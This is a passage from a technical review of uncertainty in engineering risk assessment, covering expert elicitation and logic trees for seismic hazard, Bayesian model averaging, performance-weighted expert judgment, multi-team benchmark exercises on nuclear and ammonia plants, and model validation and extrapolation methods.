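Studies like these take years. The Level 4 earthquake study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, took four, even though the experts had 15 years of geological and seismological research in the region to draw on. Six teams of three experts assessed the earthquake sources, and seven more experts worked individually on ground motion. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study for four Swiss nuclear plants, had 21 experts and also took four years. EPRI chose Level 3 for a study of ground motion in eastern North America to avoid the high cost of Level 4. That study used a team of only three but still took four years. The NRC's guidelines compare the costs of the levels only qualitatively. They put the largest increase between Levels 2 and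 3, and suggest that the project manager of a Level 3 or 4 study will need to spend at least half of their time on it.

The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equivalent for regulatory purposes, and Level 3 has become the usual choice. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, the NRC asked American plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and every plant's assessment is now based on a Level 3 study.

### Logic trees

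The evaluators record their conclusions in a logic tree, which looks like an event tree except that its branches are rival models and parameter values instead of possible events in an accident. Each path from the root to a tip is one complete hazard model, and its weight is the product of its branch weights.

Suppose experts disagree about two source models, which predict where earthquakes will occur, and about two ground-motion models. They give a weight of 0.6 to the source model based on mapped zones and 0.4 to the one based on the smoothed pattern of past earthquakes. They give the ground-motion models weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The frequencies below are invented and refer to shaking above some fixed strength.

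| Source model | Ground-motion model | Weight | Times per million years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped zones | A | 0.42 | 20 | 8.4 |
| Mapped zones | B | 0.18 | 60 | 10.8 |
| Smoothed pattern | A | 0.28 | 50 | 14 |
| Smoothed pattern | B | 0.12 | 400 | 48 |

The mean is about 81 and the median 50. More than half of the mean comes from the last row, which has the lowest weight. If the experts had given that path a weight of 0.06 instead of 0.12 and moved the difference to the first row, the mean would have been about 58. Nobody can distinguish those two weights by introspection, so such a mean has an uncertainty that the calculation does not show.

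Real logic trees are far larger. Hanks and colleagues report about 10^20 combinations of branches in past studies, too many to calculate one by one. Many branches hardly affect the hazard, so analysts can cut them if the experts agree. They can also replace the whole tree with a simpler one that gives similar results, but they can then no longer trace the effect of one expert's choice. Simplified models for Yucca Mountain and PEGASOS cut computing time by a factor of about 100, but the experts who built the original trees neither developed nor reviewed the simplified models.

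### The "center, body, and range"

The committee wanted a study to represent the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would reach. The center is roughly the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the credible extremes. At first, these specialists were the whole technical community, imagined as if everyone in it had seen the study's data and taken part in its debates. Hanks and colleagues found that participants struggled with the idea of representing a hypothetical community. The NRC now refers to technically defensible interpretations instead, which makes the evaluators responsible for judging the models themselves.

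Under the current rules, they must leave out any model they consider indefensible rather than give it a token weight to look inclusive. This is sensible because a small weight on an extreme model can raise the mean a lot, as the example above shows. But the NRC also warns that experts tend to make their ranges too narrow, partly because the published models may not cover all the possibilities. A study that rejects a model for lack of support can therefore still get the range wrong.

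Nobody can check whether a study has captured the range. Hanks and colleagues say that the only way to check would be to repeat the whole process with different experts, which nobody had done as of 2009. According to the NRC, no quantitative test exists, and if one did, the study would be unnecessary. Confidence therefore has to come from the procedure and the reviewers' endorsement. These are reasonable evidence that a study was thorough and honest, but little evidence of how close its result is to the truth.

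A second panel would also not be very independent of the first. Hanks and colleagues count several dozen US ground-motion specialists but only five or six acknowledged leaders, who had by then appeared repeatedly in major studies for 20 years or more. The facilitators of PEGASOS had all worked on Yucca Mountain.

Yucca Mountain also had a volcanic hazard study, completed in 1996 by ten experts chosen from 70 candidates. Within a few years, aerial magnetic surveys suggested there might be unrecognised volcanic centres buried under the sediment nearby. The Department of Energy had some of the area drilled, and a panel of eight experts made completely new assessments. The case shows that a panel can follow the procedure with 15 years of data and still lack important evidence. It doesn't show whether two panels would agree on the same evidence, since the evidence had changed.

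When analysts extended the Yucca Mountain earthquake study to shaking expected once in 100 million years, the calculated ground motions became extremely large. The Department of Energy paid for a five-year programme that included research on the physical limits of ground motion, and PEGASOS included maximum ground-motion values from the start. A set of weighted models that seems reasonable for ordinary earthquakes can give doubtful results for much rarer ones.

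### What a weight means

Experts give the weights in a logic tree different meanings. For Yucca Mountain, experts estimated the ground motion from many precisely described earthquakes, such as one of magnitude 6.5 at a site 4 kilometres from the fault. Their weights could be treated as probabilities because each referred to a possible value of a definite quantity, but the experts had to answer an enormous number of questions. In PEGASOS, the experts instead weighted whole models by scientific merit, which was quicker and easier for outsiders to follow. The leader of its ground-motion panel accepted that these weights expressed "relative merit, not probabilities". But a mean calculated from the weights is an expected value only if the weights are probabilities.

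Bayesian model averaging gives the weights a precise meaning. Call the quantity to be predicted y, the data D and the rival models M_1, M_2 and so on. Then

P(y|D) = sum over k of P(y|M_k, D) × P(M_k|D)

Each model makes its own prediction, and its weight is the probability that it is the right model given the data. Bayes' rule supplies the weight:

P(M_k|D) = P(D|M_k) × P(M_k) ÷ sum over all models j of P(D|M_j) × P(M_j)

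Here P(M_k) is the model's weight before the data are considered, and P(D|M_k) is the probability of the data under that model. Suppose engineers test ten uncooled seals, independently and under realistic conditions, and none fails. Under the first seal model, with a failure probability of 0.02, the probability of this result is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. Under the second, with a failure probability of 0.2, it is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The second model's weight therefore falls from 0.1 to about 0.014, and the mean core damage frequency falls from 1.9 to 1.1 in a million.

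The rule works well here because one of the models may be about right. Suppose instead that eight of the ten seals fail. Both models predict this result poorly, but the first does so much worse that the second's weight rises to more than 0.999999. The average then gives a failure probability of 0.2, although the tests suggest something near 0.8. Under the second model, eight or more failures should happen only about once in 13,000 tests of ten seals. Because the weights must add up to 1, evidence against every model on the list still leaves one of them with nearly all the weight.

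The NRC's *Combined Estimation of Hydrogeologic Conceptual Model and Parameter Uncertainty* (2004), which applies this method to underground rock and water, acknowledges that the weights are valid only for comparing the listed models, and that the average understates the uncertainty if the list does not cover the full range of possibilities. Analysts can reserve some weight for "none of these", but an unspecified model makes no prediction to include in the average.

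If every model is an approximation, the probability that any of them is exactly true is zero, so the weights cannot be probabilities of truth. A weight could instead mean the chance that a model will turn out to be the best on the list, but the best model may still be poor. It is more useful to treat the weights as a method for making predictions and test how well it works.

The NRC report includes such a test. Researchers had measured how easily air passes through fractured rock at 184 points in six boreholes, and they considered seven statistical models of how this varies from place to place. Standard criteria did not clearly favour any of them. They dropped the models with negligible weights and averaged the rest. They then left out some boreholes in turn, predicted the missing measurements from the others, and found that the average predicted better than any single model by both of their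 measures. This is good evidence for averaging, but all the predictions were for the same block of rock. For uncooled seals there are hardly any data, and without data the formula returns the experts' original weights.

### Alternatives to averaging

The simplest alternative is to report each model's result separately with its weight. The decision-maker then learns that the experts see a 0.1 chance that the frequency is 10 in a million. An owner could respond by improving the backup injection. An owner who saw only the mean of 1.9 in a million would not know that this might be worthwhile.

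Another is to keep one model and estimate its error. Enrico Zio and George Apostolakis, the latter a member of the SSHAC committee, compared this with the weighting of alternatives in a 1996 paper on radioactive waste repositories. Under the first approach, experts list the plausible models and give each a probability. Under the second, they choose a reference model and then estimate how far reality may differ from it, using an adjustment factor that is added to the model's result or multiplies it:

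true value = model's result × adjustment factor

Suppose the experts take the first seal model, which gives 1 in a million, as their reference. They think the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below twice that value, and has a 5 per cent chance of being more than ten times as high. If the ratio of the true frequency to the reference value has a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples, the mean frequency is about 3.2 in a million and the chance of exceeding the limit of 5 in a million is about 17 per cent.

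An adjustment factor is attractive because the experts do not need a complete list of models. It can allow for mechanisms that nobody has modelled, and it can give values between those of the two models. But the experts must judge the size of an error whose cause they may be unable to name, whereas someone who weights two seal models can at least argue about how O-rings behave when hot. The factor also applies only to the quantity the experts had in mind, so adjusting the failure probability does not correct the predicted leak rate. Engineers who compare simulations with experiments face the same problem with model discrepancy, but they usually have measurements to start from.

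### Scoring the experts

The methods described so far mostly treat experts as equally credible. In a Level 4 study, for instance, the goal is equal weights, because the evaluators have all had the same information. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology proposed testing this assumption. In his "classical model", experts answer some questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the results determine how much weight their other answers get.

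Experts answer these seed questions in the same form as the rest, giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Those three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, the true values should fall in the four intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Over 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

Suppose an overconfident expert gets 4, 6, 6 and 4, so that 8 of the 20 true values lie outside ranges that should have missed only 2. The method measures the departure from the expected pattern as

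2 × N × sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell into an interval and p the share that should have. The result here is about 12.4. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance. For this expert it is about 0.006, using the standard chi-squared approximation, while the expert who got 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1.

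Weighting by calibration alone would reward experts who give safe but uselessly wide ranges. The method therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher the more an expert's distributions concentrate on a few values. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. Calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does. If the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high as the other's, he would still get only about 1 per cent of the total weight.

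Critics objected that early comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights in Cooke's method and to test it, which gave it an unfair advantage. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, predicted it with weights based on the others, and found no clear benefit over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test was biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for predicting that same question.

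Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test in 2017, using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights with 80 per cent of each study's seed questions, used them to predict the answers to the rest, and repeated this with different choices of questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001.

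Performance weighting had the higher combined score because its predictions were sharper, although they were less well calibrated. Its distributions were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but their statistical accuracy on new questions was only about three-quarters as high. That trade-off may suit a forecaster who needs a usable estimate, but it is less clearly an improvement for a safety regulator, who worries most about ranges that are too narrow.

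Performance weighting can also give most of the weight to one or two experts, and if they favour the same model, its rivals get almost none. The joint study by the NRC and the European Commission, which Cooke himself co-authored, collected the answers needed for performance weighting but used equal weights for its main results. Goossens and Cooke say one of the main reasons was that equal weights kept different modelling perspectives in the combined distributions.

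### From measurable quantities to model structure

Seed questions need known answers, so they cover things somebody has measured. For the pump seals, organisers could ask about leakage in normal operation or O-ring strength in laboratory tests, but the PRA depends on how the seals behave without cooling.

Good performance on the seed questions should carry over somewhat to judgments about models. Overconfidence is partly a personal habit, so an expert whose ranges miss 8 of 20 measured values is unlikely to be better at judging what nobody has measured. A bad score is therefore a sound reason to discount the expert's opinion about models.

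A good score on seed questions is limited evidence that an expert's model is complete. A model that omits whatever makes the seals fail when hot can still predict leakage accurately in normal operation, because that mechanism does not affect the measurements. If several experts use this model, they may all score well, and the method will then give a high combined weight to their shared mistake. The method can detect the mistake only if a seed question involves the missing mechanism, and organisers who already knew which mechanism was missing would have little need to ask about it.

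A European exercise on severe accidents tried to examine expert judgment about both parameters and model structure. Cojazzi, Fogli and colleagues (2001) report in *Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2* that participants applied five structured methods to the same parameter-estimation problem and compared the results using measures designed for the purpose. A second phase was to test the methods on developing an accident scenario, where experts have to decide what could happen as well as how likely it is. Participants did only preliminary work on that phase, mostly after the project had ended, so the exercise provides little evidence on whether methods that work for parameters also work for model structure.

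## How far independent analysts differ on the same system

One way to test a risk assessment is to have several teams assess the same plant separately and compare their answers. Safety researchers call this a benchmark exercise. Every team gets the same drawings and procedures, and often a site visit. The plant is fixed, so any difference between two answers comes from the analysts or their models.

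Organisers usually run an exercise in rounds. The teams first work as they would for a client. The organisers then fix some assumptions, such as the length of a pipe, and everyone recalculates. If the spread (here, the highest estimate divided by the lowest) shrinks, the teams' different choices for those assumptions caused part of the original spread.

Model effects are hard to separate from analyst effects. A model effect is the change in the answer when one analyst switches to another model but keeps the same inputs. An analyst effect is the difference between the answers two people get with the same model. In most exercises each team brings its own method, so the spread in their answers contains both effects.

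The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised four benchmark exercises on nuclear plants, covering system reliability, common cause failures, human errors and whole accident sequences (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), the centre wanted to measure the uncertainties and eventually arrive at consensus procedures.

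In the systems exercise, teams gave error ranges with their estimates. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) points out that these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. An owner who had hired only one of the teams could not have told from its error range how far outside it another team's answer might lie.

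Ten teams studied common cause failures in the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup water supply for the steam generators, at the Grohnde reactor in Germany. They had to identify, model and quantify these failures, which can disable several redundant parts together, as a batch of bad fuel could stop both diesel generators in the earlier example. Identification matters a lot because a team that doesn't think of bad fuel has in effect given it a probability of zero.

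### Two exercises on ammonia storage

At a chemical plant, analysts also have to calculate where released gas goes and whom it harms. Between 1988 and 1990 the Joint Research Centre had eleven teams analyse an ammonia storage plant. According to Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, most teams searched the process systematically for possible failures and then selected the releases worth calculating. Four teams instead reviewed every plausible break in a pipe or component and estimated its frequency from historical data and judgement. Results differed a lot between the two approaches, and also between teams that used the same one. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) calls the differences "very large" and adds that the organisers could not analyse the sources of these differences in enough detail.

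The ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) tried to do so with seven teams and another ammonia store. This plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. The teams visited it once and then sent questions to the organisers, who gave every team the answers. All seven identified the most important hazards, but six also estimated frequencies, and their estimates differed by factors of up to about 25,000. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use, the number of deliveries and the number of tanks in use, and the teams recalculated. The table is based on the frequencies in Lauridsen and colleagues' report.

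| Event | Spread with the teams' own assumptions | Spread with shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Pipeline feeding the plant leaks badly | 42 | 26 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
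| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The spread for the 10-inch pipe came mostly from confusion about the plant. Teams assumed lengths between 10 and 900 metres. Some took the pipe to be in use all year, while one counted only 20 hours. With 100 metres of pipe, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per metre per year and 20 hours of use, the frequency is

100 × 0.0000001 × 20/8,760 = about 2 in 100 million a year

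which is the lowest estimate. With 900 metres in constant use and twice the failure rate, it is 1.8 in 10,000, close to one of the highest. These teams hardly disagreed about how pipes break. Lauridsen and colleagues accept that the exercise itself caused some of this, because the plant's staff took little part in the analysis. To that extent, the first-round spread overstates how much the same teams would differ in ordinary work.

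Shared assumptions helped much less with the loading arms, which connect a truck or ship to the plant. The team with the highest estimate for the truck's arm had split the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Generic data existed only for the arm breaking, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses dominated the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. Without that estimate, the spread would be about 40. But trucks can move by accident, and an analyst who omits this because no database covers it will underestimate the risk. The exercise could not show whether the outlier was the worst estimate or the most complete one.

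The spread in estimates for the truck's tank grew in the recalculation, where one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. That team had already assumed the ten deliveries a year that the organisers then prescribed, so something else in its analysis must have changed.

The organisers found many further causes. Teams used different databases or took different numbers from the same one, and only some included valves and flanges in the failure rate of a pipe. Lauridsen and colleagues group such choices under "operational" uncertainty, which arises from an analyst's judgement, habits, access to data and limited time, even where the knowledge exists. They could not measure the effect of model structure separately because the teams' event trees and fault trees contained different events, so the models could not all be run on the same inputs.

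One difference in method did have a visible effect. The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause an accident, instead of estimating frequencies. It ranked a burst truck tank among the most likely events, while the other six teams all ranked it least likely. It ranked a failure of the ship's arm among the least likely, while four of the six ranked it most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that the number of safety barriers is a poor guide to risk without a judgement of how good each barrier is. The other six teams agreed much better on the order of the events than on their frequencies.

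The teams also disagreed about consequences. If a ship's tank breaks, some of the ammonia dissolves in the water and some evaporates, and estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. Estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1 per cent of people in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues say that knowledge of this kind of release was not yet settled, so much of the disagreement is probably model-form uncertainty.

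The teams' results for the refrigerated tank differed mainly because they interpreted the scenario's wording differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole contents escape at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks but the concrete wall around it holds the liquid, and one assumed that 40 per cent of the roof breaks. The lethal distances they calculated ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. The organisers rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk, ahead of the differences between gas-dispersion programs.

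Planners use such results to decide what people may build near a plant. They draw contours of equal risk, where risk is the yearly chance that an accident at the plant would kill a person who stayed in one place all the time. Across the teams, the average radius of the 1-in-100,000 contour ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, and that of the 1-in-a-million contour from 820 to 1,676 metres. Dutch rules for new plants use the 1-in-a-million contour, so the choice of team could have doubled the radius of the restricted zone.

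Despite this spread, the teams all found the plant unacceptable under the Dutch limit for existing plants, which allows accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year to affect no more than 10 people. The teams' figures ranged from 20 to 2,000. The organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the plant, which made agreement easy. If the true figure had been near 10, the same hundredfold spread would have left the decision open.

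### One gas model, several users

The ammonia exercises could not show which team was right because the accidents had not happened. Measurements do exist for one step of the calculation, the spread of the gas cloud. *Pressure-Liquefied Ammonia Jet Dispersion* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports work from 2021 to 2024 that compared predictions with two series of field trials from the 1980s and 1990s, Desert Tortoise and FLADIS. In those trials, researchers released ammonia outdoors and recorded its concentration with arcs of sensors at several distances downwind.

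Twenty-one teams from North America and Europe supplied 27 sets of results. Their models ranged from charts fitted to past data to computational fluid dynamics, which solves the equations of air flow on a grid. At any distance, the predicted peak concentrations varied by up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Most models still met the usual acceptance criteria when given appropriate inputs. No class of model was better than the rest, and some charts agreed with the data as closely as some fluid dynamics models did.

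Several teams used the same model to predict the same trials, and in most cases their predictions differed. This is clear evidence of an analyst effect, because the differences must have come from the inputs and settings the teams chose, or from mistakes. A more elaborate model would not remove these differences, and would probably give its users more settings to choose. Appropriate inputs are also harder to choose in a risk assessment, where the analyst has to decide the size of the hole and the weather for an accident that has not occurred.

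### Predicting operators' mistakes

Many accident sequences depend on whether the operators do the right thing in time. Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that they fail. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes the Joint Research Centre's exercise, in which fifteen teams from eleven countries analysed routine tests and maintenance at a German pressurised-water reactor, and a loss of grid power in which operators had 40 minutes before the water in a steam generator fell to a critical level.

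In the first round, the teams divided the maintenance work into such different subtasks that nobody could compare their results. The organisers then specified which failures to analyse and told the teams to use both THERP, which supplies tables of error probabilities for common actions, and SLIM, in which analysts rate the conditions of a task and convert the ratings into a probability. The results still differed widely. In the last round, the organisers supplied the complete analysis of a single error, the failure to notice that a port on a valve had not closed, and asked only for its probability. This reduced the differences, but they remained considerable. Even with THERP, teams consulted different tables, or different entries in the same table.

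According to Boring and colleagues, the analyses broken down in the most detail tended to miss the most important errors. They also criticise the exercise for comparing only single values, since the teams' uncertainty ranges might have overlapped, and note that some teams may have had little experience with the methods they had to use. No one compared the predictions with what real operators did.

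An experiment by the psychologist Bernhard Zimolong, which Boring and colleagues also review, compared predicted error rates with observed ones. Forty-eight people ran a simulated factory under twelve conditions that varied their motivation, workload and amount of information to handle. Their overall error rate was 0.029. SLIM had predicted 0.037, and THERP either 0.016 or 0.024, depending on an adjustment. These predictions of the average were good, but when judges ranked the twelve conditions by difficulty, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual one. The judges were not experts, so this is weak evidence against the methods, but it shows that predictions can be accurate on average and still be poor for particular conditions.

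The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared analysts' predictions with the performance of fourteen crews of licensed operators in simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway. The accidents were a broken tube in a steam generator and a loss of feedwater, each in an easy and a complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at fifteen actions, without knowing the results. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the assessors studied the predictions before seeing the crews' results.

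After the tube broke, the crews had to find the damaged steam generator and isolate it. All 14 crews succeeded in the easy version. In the complex version, radiation readings that would normally help them had failed, and 7 of the 14 did not succeed. One team of analysts had predicted a failure probability of 0.02. If that were correct and the crews were independent, seven or more failures would occur in about 4 of every billion such experiments. A different team had predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for another action, and every crew failed at it.

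The predicted probabilities varied significantly between methods, even though the NRC had strictly defined the scenarios and failures. In some analyses, the probabilities for actions of very different difficulty differed by less than a factor of ten. No method was consistently too high or too low. This is awkward for regulators, who sometimes accept a simple method as a first screen because they assume it overstates the risk. ASEP, a short procedure that gave some of the low predictions above, has a reputation for overstating risk.

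The NRC attributes much of the optimism to analysts who assumed that operators have nothing left to diagnose once they are following emergency procedures. In the simulator, crews had to keep diagnosing the situation as they went through the steps, and they did so in different ways.

The NRC did not examine whether different teams using the same method would get the same result. For the later US study, which Forester, Liao and colleagues report, the organisers recruited nine teams and had two of them use each of several methods. The international study also allows a small comparison, because two of its teams used ASEP. One action in the complex loss of feedwater was difficult because some of the water-level readings were misleading. One team included the time operators would need for diagnosis and predicted a failure probability of 0.312, although no crew failed. The other assumed that no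 diagnosis was necessary and treated the action like the easy version. The difference is an analyst effect, but it also reflects a defect in ASEP, which gives too little guidance on when to include diagnosis.

Experience with data can improve predictions. A team using ATHEANA, a method that relies on expert judgement about how an accident could mislead operators, mostly predicted the failure probabilities for the tube rupture poorly. After seeing the results, it adjusted its approach and predicted those for the loss of feedwater very closely. By then it knew how the Halden crews worked, so the improvement might not carry over to another plant.

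### When the teams agree

Between 2017 and 2021, six organisations separately modelled the digital protection system of an imaginary nuclear plant. In *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (2023), Porthin, Shin and colleagues report that the models gave core damage frequencies of 6.3 to 7.8 per 100,000 years, a small spread. The models ranged from compact to very detailed, but the level of detail made little difference to the results.

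The "extreme variability" in the first results came from the teams' choices about which redundant components could fail together from a single cause. The teams therefore agreed on one cautious set of choices so that they could compare the rest of their models. They also corrected mistakes that the comparison exposed, such as misread units in the reliability data. About 5.1 of the 6.3 to 7.8 came from failures outside the protection system, which every team described in the same simple way. The protection system itself added between about 1.2 and 2.7, so the teams still differed by about a factor of two on the part they had set out to study.

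The teams then recalculated, assuming that the two halves of the protection system could never fail from the same cause. The probability that the system would fail to order a reactor shutdown fell about a thousandfold in every model. The core damage frequencies now lay between 5.08 and 5.10 in 100,000, so the teams agreed even more closely than before. Porthin and colleagues thought both assumptions had merits, but the two cannot both be true of one plant. The close agreement under each shows that the teams could calculate consistently once they had settled the assumption, but it is not evidence that either assumption is correct.

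Agreement between methods can be misleading in the same way. In the Joint Research Centre's exercise on human errors, THERP and SLIM often gave similar probabilities. Boring and colleagues explain that some teams had calibrated SLIM with THERP's values, so the results were not independent.

Analysts commonly assume that a crew that has failed at one action is more likely to fail at the next. In the Halden experiments, most of the analyst teams applied this rule to crews that had not started an emergency cooling method called "bleed and feed" before the steam generators ran dry. They predicted a high chance that these crews would also fail to start it before the core was damaged, but all of those crews started it in time. The NRC suggests that new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover from an earlier failure, which the usual rule does not account for.

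## Validation against experiments and the problem of extrapolation

Analysts can check their answers against measurements, as they did with the outdoor ammonia trials. But engineers mostly need predictions for conditions nobody has tested. The validation domain is the set of conditions covered by experiments, and the application domain is the set of conditions in which engineers will use the model. If the application domain lies inside the validation domain, they can estimate the model's error by interpolating between tests. Otherwise they have to extrapolate, and their estimate depends on what they assume about an error nobody has observed.

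### From uncertain inputs to a probability box

*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) sets out a procedure that covers all these sources of error. Its example is a wind tunnel that blows air at eight times the speed of sound. If the air in the test section falls below 80 kelvin, it can condense and damage the object being tested. A single simulation run gives 85.3 kelvin, which looks safe.

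The engineers begin by listing the uncertain inputs. They assign a probability distribution to any input that varies at random, such as the temperature of the air supply, which varies from run to run around 1,200 K with a standard deviation of 40 K. If an input is uncertain only because nobody knows its value, they assign it an interval. For example, the effective radius of the test section depends on whether the slow layer of air along the wall is smooth or turbulent. Nobody has measured this, so the engineers let the radius be anything from 0.13 to 0.14 metres, without treating any value in that range as more likely than another.

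Nuclear analysts would usually put a distribution over the radius too, as a degree of belief. The objection is that distributions can make extremes look improbable without evidence. If ten unknown inputs each have a uniform distribution, and the analyst treats them as independent, the probability that all ten lie in the top tenth of their ranges is 1 in 10 billion, even though no observation justifies that number. Intervals avoid this problem but give a wider result, which may be too wide to help with a decision.

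Roy and Oberkampf next estimated the numerical error. They ran the simulation with the tunnel divided into 128, 256 and 512 cells and got 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 K. The second change is about a quarter of the first, as theory predicts for this program, so they could estimate that the result would approach 85.998 K as the cells got finer. The coarsest version, which they used for the remaining runs, is therefore about 0.69 K too low. They multiplied this by a safety factor of 1.25 to get a numerical uncertainty of 0.86 K.

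To combine the two kinds of input, they picked ten values of the radius and ran the simulation with 100 random supply temperatures for each. Each set of 100 runs gives a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that the air is no warmer than a given temperature. The outer edges of the ten curves form a probability box, or p-box. At 80 K, for example, the box gives a lowest and a highest probability of condensation. An engineer who needs 95 per cent assurance has to reach that level even at the unfavourable edge of the box.

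### The area metric

The box so far assumes that the equations are right. To find out how wrong they are, the engineers run the model for the conditions of an experiment and compare its cumulative curve, F, with the curve of the measurements, S. The area between the curves is the area metric:

d = ∫ |F(y) − S(y)| dy

Suppose a model predicts how hot an uncooled pump seal is after ten minutes, and four runs with varying inputs give 180, 190, 200 and 210 °C. Four tests give 190, 200, 210 and 230 °C. Each value adds a step of 0.25 to its curve. (These figures are invented.)

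| Temperature range (°C) | F (model) | S (tests) | Difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 to 190 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |
| 190 to 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |
| 200 to 210 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |
| 210 to 330 | see below | | |

In the last range, F is 1 and S is 0.75 up to 230 °C, which adds 0.25 × 20 = 5 °C. Above 230 °C, both curves equal 1 and add nothing. The total is d = 12.5 °C.

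The metric has the same unit as the measured quantity, works with only a few measurements and needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. If the model's prediction is a p-box and every measurement falls inside it, d is zero. This is fair to a model when the experimenters did not record its inputs properly, but it also makes a badly documented experiment less likely to reveal an error. Random measurement noise increases d, because the extra spread in the measurements counts as model error.

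The area also doesn't show whether the model's predictions are too high or too low. If the seals in the example had reached 170, 180, 190 and 190 °C, d would again be 12.5 °C, although a seal that stays cooler than predicted is safer. Romero (2018), in *Real-Space Model Validation and Predictor-Corrector Extrapolation applied to the Sandia Cantilever Beam*, objects that comparing whole distributions produces numbers that are hard to interpret or use in engineering decisions. Romero instead measures the error, with its direction, in selected quantities such as a mean or a percentile, then finds a change in a model parameter that would reproduce the error seen in the tests. To extrapolate, Romero runs the model under the new conditions with and without that change and uses the two results to help set bounds on the correction. Romero accepts that this does not fix the model's physics, and so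 does not expect the correction to be exact under the new conditions.

### Extending the measured error

Roy and Oberkampf wanted to know the temperature at a supply pressure of 20 megapascals (MPa), but their example has experiments only at 7, 10 and 12 MPa. The area metric at those pressures is 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 K. A straight line through these values gives

d = 3.518 − 0.0608 × pressure

which is 2.30 K at 20 MPa. They then calculated a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new experiment should fall if the line is right. It is 0.97 K either side, and they took the upper end, 3.27 K.

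Finally, they widened the p-box on each side by 3.27 K for model form and 0.86 K for numerical error. The probability that the air falls below 80 K is then between 0 and 0.25, with 95 per cent confidence. The tunnel had appeared to have a 5 K safety margin, but its chance of condensation may be as high as one in four, so its operators should raise the supply temperature.

Roy and Oberkampf generated the synthetic measurements in this example by adding an assumed bias and random error to the model's output, so the example demonstrates the arithmetic but does not test whether the extrapolation is accurate. The ten measurements at 10 MPa average 82.4 K, almost 3 K colder than the model's nominal prediction, and colder is the dangerous direction. The procedure ignores the sign of this difference and widens the box equally on both sides.

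The straight line is a bigger problem, because it slopes downwards and would predict no model error at all at about 58 MPa. The prediction interval partly compensates by widening with distance from the tests, but it only measures how well a line describes three points, so it can't allow for an effect that begins at 15 MPa. The tunnel may have such an effect, because the air along the wall is smooth in all three tests and may be turbulent at 20 MPa. Roy and Oberkampf allowed for this turbulence in the interval for the radius, which they could do only because they already knew about it.

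### Adding a discrepancy term

Engineers more often use measurements to calibrate a model, adjusting its parameters until it fits. In *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance using Experimental Data*, King, Arsenlis and colleagues use the example of a tower under construction to illustrate the danger of extrapolating from a calibrated model. People time an object falling from each of the first six floors and want to predict the times from floors seven to ten. The model's times are systematically too short, and calibration does not satisfactorily remove the error. Engineers who ignore the remaining error and extrapolate get a predicted range that contains none of the later measurements.

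Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that analysts should estimate the model's error along with its parameters:

observation = model(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the experimental conditions, such as the height of the floor, and θ for the unknown parameters. The discrepancy is an unknown function of x. Kennedy and O'Hagan described it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which neighbouring points tend to have similar values. In its simplest form, the average curve is zero before the analyst adds any data. Adding data moves the average towards the observed errors, but far from the data it returns to zero.

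This gives good predictions between measurements, but it does not reveal θ. Whatever value an analyst chooses for θ, there is a discrepancy that makes the fit perfect:

discrepancy(x) = reality(x) − model(x, θ)

Even unlimited data would determine only the sum of the model and the discrepancy. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable.

### The simple machine

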